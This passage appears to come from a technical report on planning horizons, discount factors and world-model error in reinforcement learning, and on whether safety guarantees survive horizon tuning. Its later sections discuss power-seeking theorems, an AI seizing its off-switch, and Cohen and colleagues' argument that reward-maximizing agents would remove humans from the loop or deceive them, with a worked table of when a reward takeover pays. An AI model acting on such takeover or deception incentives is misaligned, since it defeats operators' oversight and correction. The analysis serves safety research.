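| Task | *HaM-World*, 3 steps | *HaM-World*, 20 steps | TD-MPC2, 3 steps | TD-MPC2, 20 steps | TD-MPC2 has the lower error from |
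|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 1.28 | 14.05 | 3.34 | 3.68 | 7 steps |
| Finger Spin | 0.72 | 11.55 | 3.48 | 3.90 | 10 steps |
| Cheetah | 1.21 | 9.45 | 4.28 | 4.91 | 15 steps |
| Cartpole | 0.77 | 7.30 | 4.66 | 5.34 | 20 steps |

By this measure, the model that is more accurate in a five-step rollout is less accurate in a twenty-step one. The comparison is imperfect because each system has its own latent space, so equal errors may not mean equally bad predictions. Error growth within each system is easier to interpret. Between 3 and 20 steps, the error of the *HaM-World* model grew by a factor of 8 to 16, while TD-MPC2's grew by only 10% to 15%. The two tasks with the largest *HaM-World* errors at 20 steps were also the ones where planning further than six steps didn't help.

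Model error may not account for the whole loss at 20 steps. The planner searched with the same number of candidates at every length, and there are many more possible sequences of 20 actions than of 6, so the search was probably less thorough at 20 steps. The experiment varied the planning length only for the *HaM-World* model, so it didn't test whether TD-MPC2 could use longer rollouts, as its flatter errors suggest.

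Lower error over short rollouts did lead to better choices. In 600 test situations, both models scored the same 64 candidate action sequences from the same starting state, and the researchers ran each sequence in the simulator to find the best one. The *HaM-World* model picked that sequence 33% of the time, and TD-MPC2 picked it 15% of the time. The correlation between predicted and true rankings was 0.42 for *HaM-World* and 0.26 for TD-MPC2. Both models therefore often misranked the candidates, even over short rollouts.

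How far ahead a model stays accurate also depends on how it was trained. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, point out that training usually teaches a model to turn latent states into observations only when those states are close to real data. In a long rollout, the latent states drift away from real data, so the model has to interpret states it was never trained on. Shah and Shrestha added a training term that runs the model on its own predictions and penalizes errors in the resulting observations. On a standard chaotic system, this increased how long predictions stayed accurate from 3.87 to 6.97 units without adding parameters.

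The new training term didn't clearly improve control. Shah and Shrestha tested it on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, and gave the models with and without the term the same number of training updates. The differences in reward were small, and neither kind of model was consistently better. When the planner ran the models as they had run in training, planning with either kind did about as well as planning with the true dynamics. In these tasks, the original models were already accurate enough for the planner, so better long-range predictions could improve control only a little.

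## How can a good horizon be chosen without knowing the true environment?

A designer can't compute γ* from data because it depends on the true environment. Minimizing the bound in Theorem 2 doesn't solve this, because with small samples the bound is lowest at a discount factor of 0. A designer with little data needs another way to estimate how well a plan will do.

### Cross-validation

In supervised learning, designers often choose a setting by holding back part of the data, training on the rest with each candidate setting, and keeping the setting that does best on the part they held back. Jiang and colleagues apply this method to the discount factor:

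1. Break the recorded trajectories into single transitions and divide these at random into k equal groups, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside. Estimate a training model from the other folds and a validation model from the fold set aside.
3. For each candidate discount factor, find the policy that is optimal in the training model.
4. Compute that policy's value in the validation model at the evaluation discount factor, averaged over all states.
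5. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and choose the discount factor with the highest average score.

The fourth step has to use the evaluation discount factor. If each candidate were scored at its own discount factor, low discount factors would score lower simply because they count less of the future reward.

Jiang and colleagues tested three-fold cross-validation on the 10,000 random problems in which no fixed discount factor had worked well for every amount of data. It came close to the best of three fixed discount factors (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) at every sample size, because it chose higher discount factors as the data grew. Short horizons lose little reward in these problems, so the test doesn't show whether cross-validation would keep an agent from missing a distant reward.

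### Why a small validation set misleads

Suppose a machine has two modes. Careful mode earns 0.4 per step and never fails. Fast mode earns 1 per step, but each step has a 10% chance of breaking the machine, after which it earns nothing more. At a discount factor of 0.99, careful mode is worth 40 and fast mode is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 9.2. A planner with an exact model chooses fast mode only if its discount factor is below 0.9375.

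Suppose a validation fold contains five trials of fast mode. The estimated chance of surviving a step is right on average, but the value computed from it is too high on average, because value rises ever more steeply as the survival probability approaches 1. In 59% of such folds the machine never breaks, so fast mode's value in the validation model is 100. If it breaks once, the value is 4.8. The average over all possible folds is about 61, more than six times the true value. With 100 trials in a fold, the average is about 10.

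This bias can make cross-validation choose the wrong horizon. Suppose the agent has seen one breakdown in fifteen trials, an outcome with a probability of about one third, and splits the trials into three folds of five. The table shows the scores for two candidate discount factors.

| Fold set aside | Planner at 0.8 | Planner at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The fold with the breakdown | fast, scores 4.8 | fast, scores 4.8 |
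| Each of the other two folds | fast, scores 100 | careful, scores 40 |
| Average of the three folds | 68.3 | 28.3 |

Cross-validation chooses 0.8. Planning at 0.8 with all fifteen trials then leads to fast mode, which loses 30.8 in the true environment. Planning at 0.99 would have led to careful mode and lost nothing.

Jiang and colleagues warn that a policy that considers only early rewards can look good in a model built from a small fold, because such a model contains less randomness than the environment. They add that the bias shrinks much faster than the variance once the sample is large enough, but that samples in practice are often too small. They leave better schemes to future work.

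### Using data from related tasks

An agent that faces many similar tasks can use the earlier ones to improve its model of the current one. *POMRL* studies tasks with the same states, actions and rewards but slightly different transitions. Each task's transition probabilities lie within σ of an unknown average model. For every task, the agent draws m samples of each action in each state from a simulator, then takes the following steps:

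1. Mix the observed frequencies with the average of the frequencies from all earlier tasks, giving the earlier tasks a weight of 1/(σ²(1 + 1/t)m + 1), where t is the number of the task.
2. Choose a guidance discount factor and plan in the mixed model.
3. Add the new frequencies to the average.

The weight minimizes a bound on the squared error of the mixed model. It has the same form as the weight of a prior with K invented observations, K/(K + m), where K is about 1/σ² after many tasks. If σ is 0.01, K is about 10,000, so with five new samples the agent relies almost entirely on earlier tasks. Unlike the prior implied by a lower discount factor, this one has less influence as m grows. If the agent doesn't know σ, a variant of the algorithm estimates it from the tasks seen so far.

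*POMRL* proves a bound on the average planning loss that resembles Theorem 2. If all the tasks are identical, T tasks with m samples each are equivalent to one task with mT samples. The best horizon in such a bound grows with the square root of the data, so it is four times as long for sixteen identical tasks as for one. If the tasks are unrelated, the agent gains nothing from having more of them.

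The experiments used 15 random ten-state tasks, with five samples of each action in each state and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. When the tasks were closely related, the best guidance discount factor rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7, so the effective horizon grew from about two steps to more than three. When the tasks were loosely related, the best factor stayed near 0.5 and the loss barely improved.

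Those best values came from measuring the loss in the true environment, so *POMRL* also tests two rules that an agent could follow without this information. The first sets the effective horizon to the fifth root of a measure of the data so far, a rule adapted from a 2021 paper by Dong and colleagues. Under this rule, doubling the horizon takes 32 times as much data. The second picks the discount factor that minimizes a simplified version of the bound. That minimum is at

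γ = (1 − C)/(1 + C),

where C is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as tasks accumulate. With σ = 0.01 and five samples, the formula gives 0.37 for the first task and 0.79 for the fifteenth, close to the measured best values. (*POMRL* states the rule differently for C below 1/2, where it sets the discount factor to 1, although the function it minimizes still has its lowest point at the formula's value.)

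Both rules did far better than planning with a discount factor of 0.99. The second also beat the best single discount factor chosen in hindsight. But it adds an offset between 0.25 and 0.5, a range that *POMRL* took from measured losses on the same kind of problem. A designer with a new kind of problem would have to guess the offset. The agent also needs a simulator that can sample every action, and the tasks must keep coming from the same distribution.

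### A different horizon in each state

The method mentioned earlier, which gives each state its own horizon, comes from *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The agent learns action values from real experience, but computes its learning targets by simulating up to five steps and adding a terminal value.

The method, AdaMVE, first measures how far the model's prediction is from the real next state in each recorded transition. It then treats this distance as if it were a reward and learns the total error to expect over the next h steps:

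E(s, a, h) = error of this step + γE(s′, a′, h−1).

Here s′ is the real next state and a′ is the action taken there. The agent can learn E from recorded transitions the same way it learns values, so it doesn't need the true environment. Unlike MACURA, it also doesn't need several networks to compare.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the error in an h-step value is at most E, the expected model error at that horizon, multiplied by a constant that depends on how steeply values change between nearby states. The agent doesn't know this constant, so it can't tell which horizons are safe. Instead, it averages the value estimates for all horizons from 0 to the maximum, weighting each one by exp(−E/τ). With τ = 0.01 and expected errors of 0, 0.01 and 0.03 for horizons of 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 71%, 26% and 4%. If the model is exact, all horizons get equal weight.

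In one test, an agent had to find a goal in a maze of four rooms, using a model that was exact in three rooms and random in the fourth. Learning diverged with a fixed five-step horizon. AdaMVE used a horizon of about zero in the fourth room and learned faster than a standard method without a model. It also did better than a fixed horizon on simulated navigation tasks with walls, where the agent had a model trained in an open space.

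AdaMVE did worse when the agent trained its model during the task, and was then no better than the methods it was compared with. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of tracking the errors of a changing model. AdaMVE did better than all of the other methods only after the researchers trained the model on the half of each batch with the lowest expected error, which focuses training on what the model can predict. In the same tests, the best fixed horizon was one step.

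### Other ways to limit model errors

A designer can also keep the long horizon and limit the effect of model errors differently. The table compares the main options.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for partly random actions | A chosen share of random actions | The same worst-case loss as a shorter horizon |
| Fewer parameters in the policy | A chosen size | The best policy may no longer fit |
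| A heuristic value | A guess of each state's long-term value | A poor guess leads to a poor policy |
| Training the model on its own predictions | Access to the environment during simulation | Fails when outcomes are random |
| Pessimism or worst-case planning | An estimate of the model's uncertainty | The agent avoids good actions it has rarely tried |

Arumugam and colleagues' planner assumes that the agent acts at random a share ε of the time. It therefore can't rely on a long, exact sequence of moves, which makes its policy harder to fit to the model's errors. They prove that the randomness lowers the policy's value by at most ε/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−ε))) if rewards are at most 1. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 this is 91.7, almost the same as the 90.8 that the H − h term gives for lowering the discount factor by 10%. On random problems, the loss curve was nearly a mirror image of the one for the discount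 factor, and the best ε fell as the amount of data grew. The designer therefore still has to choose ε, which is just as hard as choosing the discount factor.

They also limited the size of the policy network in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They trained a model on 40,000 recorded episodes, then used it to train policies with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger policies kept doing better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the real task.

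**A heuristic value.** Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, lower the discount factor but compensate for the missing future with a guess h(s) of each state's value. With a mixing number λ between 0 and 1, the agent uses the discount factor λγ and the reward

r + (1−λ)γh(s′).

Lowering the discount factor alone is the special case in which h is the same in every state. If h equals the true optimal value, the agent can choose correctly at any λ, even 0. If h is within e of the true optimal value after adding some constant, the bias is at most e((1−λγ)/(1−γ))². At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this bound is about 35e.

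Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states in which the agent should always move right. Halving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45 produced a shortsighted policy. Using a random policy's values as the heuristic restored the best policy at the same low discount factor, because those values increase in the direction the agent should move. Using the shortsighted policy's values didn't help, even though that policy earns more than the random one from the starting state.

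They also tested the method on simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting and agents that learned from experience without a model. Heuristics learned from recorded data sped up learning, though only slightly in one task, and in another the agent may have settled on a worse policy. Without a heuristic, the agent did no better with a lower discount factor than with its usual one, so the gain depended on the heuristic. The researchers also had to tune λ for each task.

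*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) tries to make long rollouts usable by training the model on its own predictions. In one example, a spaceship shoots at targets whose bullseyes move from side to side. The model predicts the next image from only the current one, so it can't tell which way a bullseye is moving. A model with the lowest possible one-step error misplaces a bullseye, then makes more mistakes when its flawed image becomes the next input, until the targets disappear from its predictions. Another model makes the same errors on real images but recovers from them, so it remains useful for planning.

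To produce such a model, the agent runs the environment and the model side by side with the same actions and trains the model to predict the real next state from the model's own predicted state. Talvitie proves that this prediction error bounds the value error more tightly than ordinary one-step error does if the environment is deterministic and the simulated actions don't depend on the state. If outcomes are random, the method can penalize a perfect model. For example, training counts it as an error when a coin lands heads in the environment and tails in the simulation. Talvitie's algorithm also requires resetting the environment to chosen states, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

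### Pessimism and worst-case planning

With the two-mode machine, there are also cases where no choice of horizon helps. In 21% of fifteen-trial samples, the machine never breaks in fast mode. Fast mode then has a higher estimated value than careful mode at every discount factor, so the planner loses 30.8 whatever its horizon.

A worst-case planner considers every model that fits the data reasonably well and picks the policy whose lowest value across those models is highest. The data here are fifteen trials with no breakdowns. If we count a model as fitting when it would produce that result at least 10% of the time, the breakdown rate could be as high as 14%. At that rate, fast mode is worth 6.6, so the planner correctly chooses careful mode.

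If fast mode really is safe, it is worth 100, and the worst-case planner loses 60 by avoiding it until it has seen 151 trials without a breakdown. But this caution diminishes with more data and applies only to the uncertain action, unlike the caution of a low discount factor. In larger problems, the planner must also search for the worst model at each update. It has no guarantee if the true environment lies outside the set of models it considers.

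Pessimistic methods aim for the same effect with less computation. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from recorded data, subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward wherever the model is uncertain. MOReL, from the same year, ends the simulation with a low reward when the agent enters a poorly known region, much as Kearns and Singh merged unknown states into one state without reward. How well both methods work depends on how well they estimate the model's uncertainty.

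Pessimism can also be combined with a shorter horizon. Cheng and colleagues prove that a suitably pessimistic value estimate makes a good heuristic. The remaining bias then depends only on how much the estimate undervalues the states that the best policy visits. The recorded data therefore need to cover those states, but not every state the agent might reach.

### Choosing a horizon for a small dataset

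Suppose a designer has seen one breakdown in the fifteen trials of fast mode, doesn't know the true breakdown rate, and must choose between discount factors of 0.8 and 0.99.

The designer should first plan with all the data at several discount factors. If they all give the same policy, the horizon doesn't matter. Here the plan switches from fast mode to careful mode as the discount factor rises past about 0.957.

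The next check is how much value the shorter plan loses in the estimated model at the evaluation discount factor. Careful mode is worth 40, while fast mode, the shorter plan, is worth 13.2. Fast mode would be better only if the true breakdown rate were below 1.5%, and a machine that reliable would break down at least once in fifteen trials at most about 20% of the time. The short plan is therefore better only if the model is wrong, whereas in the original stay-or-gamble problem, when the true p was 0.2, the long plan relied on a lucky estimate.

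Cross-validation favours 0.8, by 68.3 to 28.3, but this is weak evidence for a short horizon. The two scores of 100, the largest possible value, both come from folds that contain no breakdown, so the result depends on a rare event being absent from small folds.

A simulation can replace the small folds. The designer treats the estimated model as the true environment, draws many new sets of fifteen trials from it, plans with each set, and measures the loss. The planner at 0.99 loses 9.5 on average, because about 36% of the simulated sets contain no breakdown. The planner at 0.8 loses 26.8 almost every time. This check avoids the scoring bias, but any error in the estimated model affects the results, so the designer should repeat it with other plausible breakdown rates. At the true rate of 10%, the planner at 0.99 still does better, losing 6.3 on average against 30.8 for the planner at 0.8.

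Here the designer should keep 0.99. Shortening the horizon would be reasonable if the simulated loss were lowest at an intermediate discount factor and cross-validation over many random splits gave the same result. Even then, a known delayed payoff, such as the replacement machine that earns nothing for its first five steps, would be a reason not to shorten it. If the simulated loss is high only because a few actions have little data, the designer can correct those actions individually with the state-by-state prior described earlier, without changing the horizon.

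## Do safety guarantees proved for an ideal planner carry over to the real one?

The designer of the two-mode machine compared horizons by how much value each plan earned. A designer may also have to show that an agent will not do some particular thing. Many arguments of this kind reason about an ideal planner, and they have three premises:

1. The model is adequate. It predicts the consequences of actions well enough.
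2. The objective is right. At the evaluation discount factor, every policy with the forbidden behaviour is worth less than some policy without it.
3. The planner is faithful. It returns the policy that is optimal for this model, this objective and the evaluation discount factor.

If the best policy avoids a forbidden behaviour, an ideal planner will avoid it too, even when the difference in value is tiny. For example, if the best policy without the behaviour is worth 100 and the best one with it is worth 99.9, an ideal planner picks the first, but a planner that sometimes returns a slightly worse policy may pick the second.

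A designer who lowers the guidance discount factor deliberately gives up premise 3 to get a policy other than the one that ranks first under the model over the long horizon. Designers usually do this because they doubt the model, which means they doubt premise 1.

### A penalty that arrives late

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 20 now and incur a penalty of 100 twenty steps later, or decline and get nothing. The model predicts both outcomes exactly. At an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalty is 81.8, so accepting is worth −61.8 and declining is optimal. At a guidance discount factor of 0.9, the discounted penalty is only 12.2, so accepting is worth 7.8 and the planner accepts. Premises 1 and 2 hold here, so the failure comes entirely from premise 3.

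The planner declines only if its discount factor is above 0.923, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 13 steps. A planner that simulates ten steps and has no terminal value gives the penalty no weight.

The agent also doesn't learn from the first penalty. If it gets the same offer at every step, it accepts every time. After twenty steps it gains 20 and loses 100 at each step, but accepting still seems to be worth 7.8, because the penalties already on their way will arrive whatever it does now. Over the long horizon this policy is worth about −6,180.

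Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem in general, because the right correction depends on the delay.

| Steps until the penalty | Weight of a penalty of 100 at 0.99 | Weight at 0.9 | Penalty that restores the intended weight at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1 | 59.0 | 161 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 34.9 | 259 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 12.2 | 673 |
| 50 | 60.5 | 0.5 | 11,739 |

A penalty of 673 has the weight the designer intended at 20 steps, about four times that weight at five steps, and about a seventeenth of it at 50 steps.

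A faithful planner would also accept the deal if the penalty were more than 160 steps away. In that case, though, the stated objective itself ranks accepting above declining, so premise 2 does not hold.

### A faithful planner with a wrong model

Going back to the evaluation discount factor restores premise 3, but the guarantee can still fail if the model is wrong. Suppose the penalty is certain but its probability in the model is only 20%. A faithful planner at 0.99 values the deal at 20 − 16.4 = 3.6 and wrongly accepts it. In the first stay-or-gamble example, the faithful planner wrongly gambled while the planner at 0.8 correctly stayed, so neither planner is safer in every problem.

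Premise 1 is also hard to state in a form that is both true and useful. If it means that the model never reverses the true order of two policies, the standard proposed in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, then it is false for nearly every learned model, at least when the agent can choose among randomized policies.

A weaker version of the premise allows the model a one-step error of up to δ. By the simulation lemma, a faithful planner's policy can then be worse than the best one by up to 2B, where B is the limit on the error in any policy's value. Even with a faithful planner, Premise 2 must therefore require the forbidden behaviour to lower value by more than 2B. In the deal, rewards range from −100 to 20, and accepting lowers value by 61.8. At a discount factor of 0.99, 2B is below 61.8 only when δ is below about 0.000026.

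### Regret guarantees

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme for building a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and deriving safety guarantees from it. Its main tool is regret, the difference between what an algorithm would achieve if it knew the environment from the start and what it achieves while learning. A regret bound is a proven limit on that difference.

The blog post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains how such a bound could lead to safety. Suppose an AI that seizes control of its own off-switch would score badly on its objective. If we prove that the AI will score well, it follows that it won't seize the switch. The post expresses scepticism about this indirect route and favours tackling such problems directly in the algorithm's design.

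A high score can limit violations even if the planner isn't exactly optimal, provided each violation lowers the score by a large enough margin. If the expected regret is at most B and every violation adds at least Δ to the regret, the probability of a violation is at most B/Δ. For an exactly optimal planner, B is zero, so any positive Δ is enough. In the deal, Δ is 61.8, so a regret bound of 10 would limit the chance of accepting to about 16%, while a bound of 62 would allow the agent to accept every time.

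The guarantee also has to cover the algorithm the designer deploys. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes a two-step approach of proving theorems about an ideal benchmark algorithm and then proving how a different algorithm performs relative to it. A planner with a shortened horizon needs its own version of the second proof, because a proof for the same planner at the evaluation discount factor doesn't cover it.

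That proof can't exist for some tuned planners. In a reply to the post, someone who appears to be Kosoy argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over a prior distribution of possible environments. In Kosoy's agenda, the limit is usually the discount factor approaching 1, which makes the agent care about an ever longer future.

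A planner that keeps its guidance discount factor at 0.8 doesn't meet this standard if the prior includes problems like stay-or-gamble with p = 0.6. Gambling there earns 1.2 per step on average in the long run, but the planner stays and earns 1 however much data it has, so it permanently loses a sixth of the achievable reward. A planner whose horizon grows with its data can avoid this loss.

Regret bounds have another limit, unrelated to the horizon. Suppose one of two levers leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, both permanent, and the agent can learn which is which only by pulling one. No algorithm can have low regret both when the first lever is the good one and when the second is. Kosoy calls such irreversible mistakes traps. One of her proposals would let the agent sometimes hand control to a human adviser and learn from them which actions are safe. Her proofs assume that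 the adviser avoids traps and takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. They cover only the algorithm she analysed, so an agent that plans with a tuned horizon would need a new proof.

### Verification against a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods that don't need premise 3. In their formal definition, a guaranteed safe system has four parts:

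- a policy, which gives a probability for each action after any history of observations and actions;
- a world model, which gives the possible consequences of each action in each state;
- a safety specification, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy in a world model, such as the probability that no one is harmed;
- a verifier, which calculates or bounds that number.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result is in a permitted range. The definition doesn't require the policy to be optimal, and Dalrymple and colleagues state that their approach doesn't depend on how developers produced the AI. Tuning the horizon therefore doesn't undermine the guarantee, as long as the verifier checks the tuned policy. In the deal, a verifier that follows the planner's policy for 20 steps finds the penalty and rejects the policy. The planner's weight of 12 on the penalty doesn't affect this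 result.

But the verifier must look further ahead than the planner. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes verification easier, but it can hide delayed harm. If the verifier approves the agent for ten steps and the model also stops at ten, the agent can accept the deal and shut down on schedule, and the penalty arrives ten steps after the shutdown.

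A guarantee proved in an imperfect model also weakens as it covers more steps. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model then meets it in the real world with a probability of at least (1−ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000.

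The bound holds only if ε applies to the states that the chosen policy visits, and the planner can make the error rate there much higher than the model's average. For example, if the planner's route goes through a gap in a maze wall that exists only in the model, the model is certain to be wrong on that step, however accurate it is elsewhere.

A verifier that uses the planner's own model can't detect these errors. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that when a model is used to evaluate an agent, the value of the evidence depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the agent. They also distinguish what a model needs for its task from what it needs for safety, since two situations can look the same to a model that predicts reward but differ in which action is safe. In their hypothetical example, a robot's model loses track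 of an obstacle that is out of view, so the planner chooses a path that seems clear. A specification that forbids collisions doesn't help if the verifier's model has lost the obstacle too.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to model error by having the world model return a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction, and requiring the policy to meet the specification for every one of them. Suppose the two-mode machine survived all fifteen trials in fast mode, and the specification requires a 95% chance that it is still running after 20 steps. In the estimated model, fast mode never breaks the machine, so the policy passes, but the true chance is 12%. If the verifier instead considers every breakdown rate up to 14%, as the worst-case planner did, the chance could be as low as 5%, so the policy fails.

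A common objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false or become false after deployment. In their example, human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them.

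Researchers have made some progress on the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models suited to formal analysis as well as prediction. It cites work in which researchers learned models with a measurable abstraction error, meaning a known limit on how wrong the simplified model can be, and a method that uses learned local dynamics to improve a policy with a safety guarantee. These results suggest the approach is feasible, but the paper presents the combined system as a vision for future research.

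### Theorems about optimal policies

Some AI safety results about optimal policies are meant as warnings rather than assurances. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps more options open. They connected this to power-seeking, because an agent with more options can achieve more goals.

The argument relies on a symmetry. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a hall with two rooms. Each room has a different reward, and the agent picks one room and stays there forever. The three rewards can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. In four of them the best room is off the hall, so an optimal agent chooses the hall. Whenever the single room is best, swapping its reward with that of either other room makes the hall the optimal choice.

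The argument uses optimality only to assume that the agent goes to the room with the highest reward. The symmetry still holds if the agent only tends to go there. If it chooses the door to the best room 70% of the time, it is still more likely to choose the hall in four of the six cases. Turner and Tadepalli generalized this in 2022 by replacing optimality with a property they call retargetability, which roughly means that changing the agent's objective in the right way redirects it from the smaller set of options to the larger one. Many kinds of non-optimal decision-makers have this property.

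Tuning the horizon therefore doesn't necessarily break the argument. A planner with a guidance discount factor of 0.9 still optimizes exactly at 0.9, so any result that holds at every discount factor applies to it, in the model it plans with. For example, if reaching a room takes the same time through either door, the hall is best in four of six cases at any discount factor above 0.

The result changes if the hall takes longer to reach. Suppose its rooms are five steps further away, with no reward on the way, and each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The probability that the hall is the better choice is then γ⁵ × 2/3, which is 63% when the discount factor γ is 0.99 but only 39% when it is 0.9. Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems assume a discount factor close to 1 for this reason, and those theorems don't carry over to a planner with a much lower discount factor.

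Retargetability has to be shown for each kind of agent. For example, a planner that never learned about the hall's second room has no reason to prefer the hall. The theorems also give equal weight to every way of assigning rewards, which designers don't do. The theorems describe a tendency across objectives and don't predict what an agent with a given objective will do.

### Proving a loss bound for the tuned planner

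A designer can replace premise 3 with the weaker but true claim that the tuned planner's planning loss is at most B. Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues provides such a bound. Premise 2 must then require every forbidden policy to lose more than B.

This doesn't work in the deal. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10. Rewards range over 120 units, so the theorem's bound on the loss from the short horizon alone is 90 × 120 = 10,800. Accepting loses only 61.8, so the bound can't rule it out. Raising the penalty P doesn't help, because the bound is 90(P + 20) and the loss from accepting is only 0.818P − 20. A sharper theorem wouldn't help either, because the planner at 0.9 does accept, and any valid bound must be at least as large as the resulting loss.

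The approach is more promising when the forbidden behaviour destroys nearly all the value. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step, and one action starts a fault that ends all reward 20 steps later. Choosing that action loses at least 81.8 of a possible 100, so any loss bound below 81.8 rules it out. We can describe this problem with 22 states and two actions. If we count every policy, as in the earlier example, Theorem 2 gives a bound below 81.8 only with about 240,000 samples of each action in each state. The effective horizon that minimises the bound is then about 36 steps.

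A planner would probably avoid the fault with far less data, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The sharper bounds by Jiang and colleagues (2016) and Lefebvre and Durand don't help much here, because a working machine and a permanently failed one differ in value as much as two states can. These bounds are weakest for problems with permanent failures, where a safety guarantee matters most.

### Restating the guarantee for the altered model

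Lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding random jumps to the model. The tuned planner is therefore faithful to this altered model, and any theorem about faithful planners applies to it in that model.

For the deal, the altered model has a 9.1% chance of a jump at each step. The chance of going 20 steps without a jump is 15%, so the planner acts as if it had an 85% chance of escaping the penalty. This accounts for the whole error, since 15% of 81.8 is 12.2. Premise 3 now holds, but premise 1 fails because the altered model includes an escape that doesn't exist.

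The designer can still derive a true guarantee, though it is weaker than the one they wanted. If the original model is exact, a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 refuses a reward of 20 whenever a penalty of 100 follows within 15 steps. Operators can work out from this which harms the planner will ignore, and use other safeguards against those.

Guarantees that hold in every possible model carry over unchanged. Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications of this kind at the top of their scale of approaches to world modelling. One example is a limit on the force a robot's motors may apply, which we can check from the robot's outputs alone. But most harms depend on the consequences of those outputs, which we can't describe without a model.

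The equivalence holds only for the best policy, so this repair may fail for a planner that searches imperfectly. It also doesn't cover a planner that simulates a few steps and adds a learned terminal value. That planner's guarantee depends on how accurate the terminal value is, which probably leaves out late penalties if the training data contained none.

### Checking the policy instead of the planner

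The designer can also tune the planner freely and check only the policy it returns. A simple check computes the policy's value at the evaluation discount factor. For the deal, this gives −61.8 for accepting and 0 for declining, so the designer rejects a policy that accepts. The check can also use a safety specification, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, and a different model from the planner's.

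Checking one policy is easier than planning because the designer computes the value of a single policy instead of comparing many. If the model used for the check comes from data that the planner hasn't seen, the estimate also avoids the selection effect that Mannor and colleagues found in the mail-order data. This advantage disappears if the planner can keep proposing policies until one passes, because the search then selects for errors in the check as well as in the planner's model. If a bad policy has a 5% chance of passing a flawed check, and the designer submits 20 different bad policies whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 64%.

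The agent also needs a fallback for when the check fails. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe, so a system needs a trusted backup that can bring it to a safe state. They also suggest monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong. Monitoring works when an error shows up before the harm does, but in the deal everything looks normal until the penalty arrives.

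Many agents make a new plan at every step, so there is no fixed policy to check in advance. Checking each six-step plan separately would miss a penalty 20 steps away. One solution is to check that, starting from the state where each plan ends, the backup could still keep the agent safe. This requires a model of the backup's behaviour that is accurate well beyond the planner's horizon.

It is difficult to prove anything about a policy that is a large neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification is very demanding even for fairly simple software, although they expect AI to automate much of the work. They also discuss turning the network into a policy that people can understand and proving its safety directly, without a separate world model. But a policy can be more complex than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy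 that plays chess well.

Checking the policy still depends on premise 1, though it can tolerate some errors that a faithful planner can't. When the model gave a 20% chance to a penalty that was actually certain, the faithful planner accepted the deal because the expected penalty was smaller than the reward. A specification that allows at most a 1% chance of the penalty would reject the same policy in the same model. But if the model gave the penalty no chance at all, the policy would pass the check.

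## Is a system with a short planning horizon safer?

Checking a policy before deployment requires a model that can predict what the policy will do. A designer might instead hope that a short horizon gives the planner little reason to choose harmful policies. One argument for this comes from the earlier results on model error. Errors add up to less over fewer steps, so the planner gains less by exploiting them. A second argument is about the agent's incentives and applies even when the model is exact.

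### Long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that if people might withhold reward from an advanced AI system that aims to maximize it, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the loop, given the opportunity. They extend the argument from reinforcement learning to "long-term planning agents" in general, which they also expect to have an incentive to deceive people.

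A simple example shows why the planning horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and knows that its operators will cut off the reward on a certain date. It can prevent this by taking control of the reward, but it earns nothing while it prepares. If it finishes preparing before the cut-off, it keeps its reward forever.

| Discount factor | When a five-step takeover becomes worthwhile | Longest preparation that is ever worthwhile |
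|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 steps before the cut-off | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 300 steps before | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | about 5,300 steps before | 692 steps |

A planner with a discount factor of 0.9 never chooses a takeover that needs seven steps of preparation, because it would lose more reward than it would gain. If taking control of a well-guarded system requires long preparation, a short horizon removes the incentive to do so.

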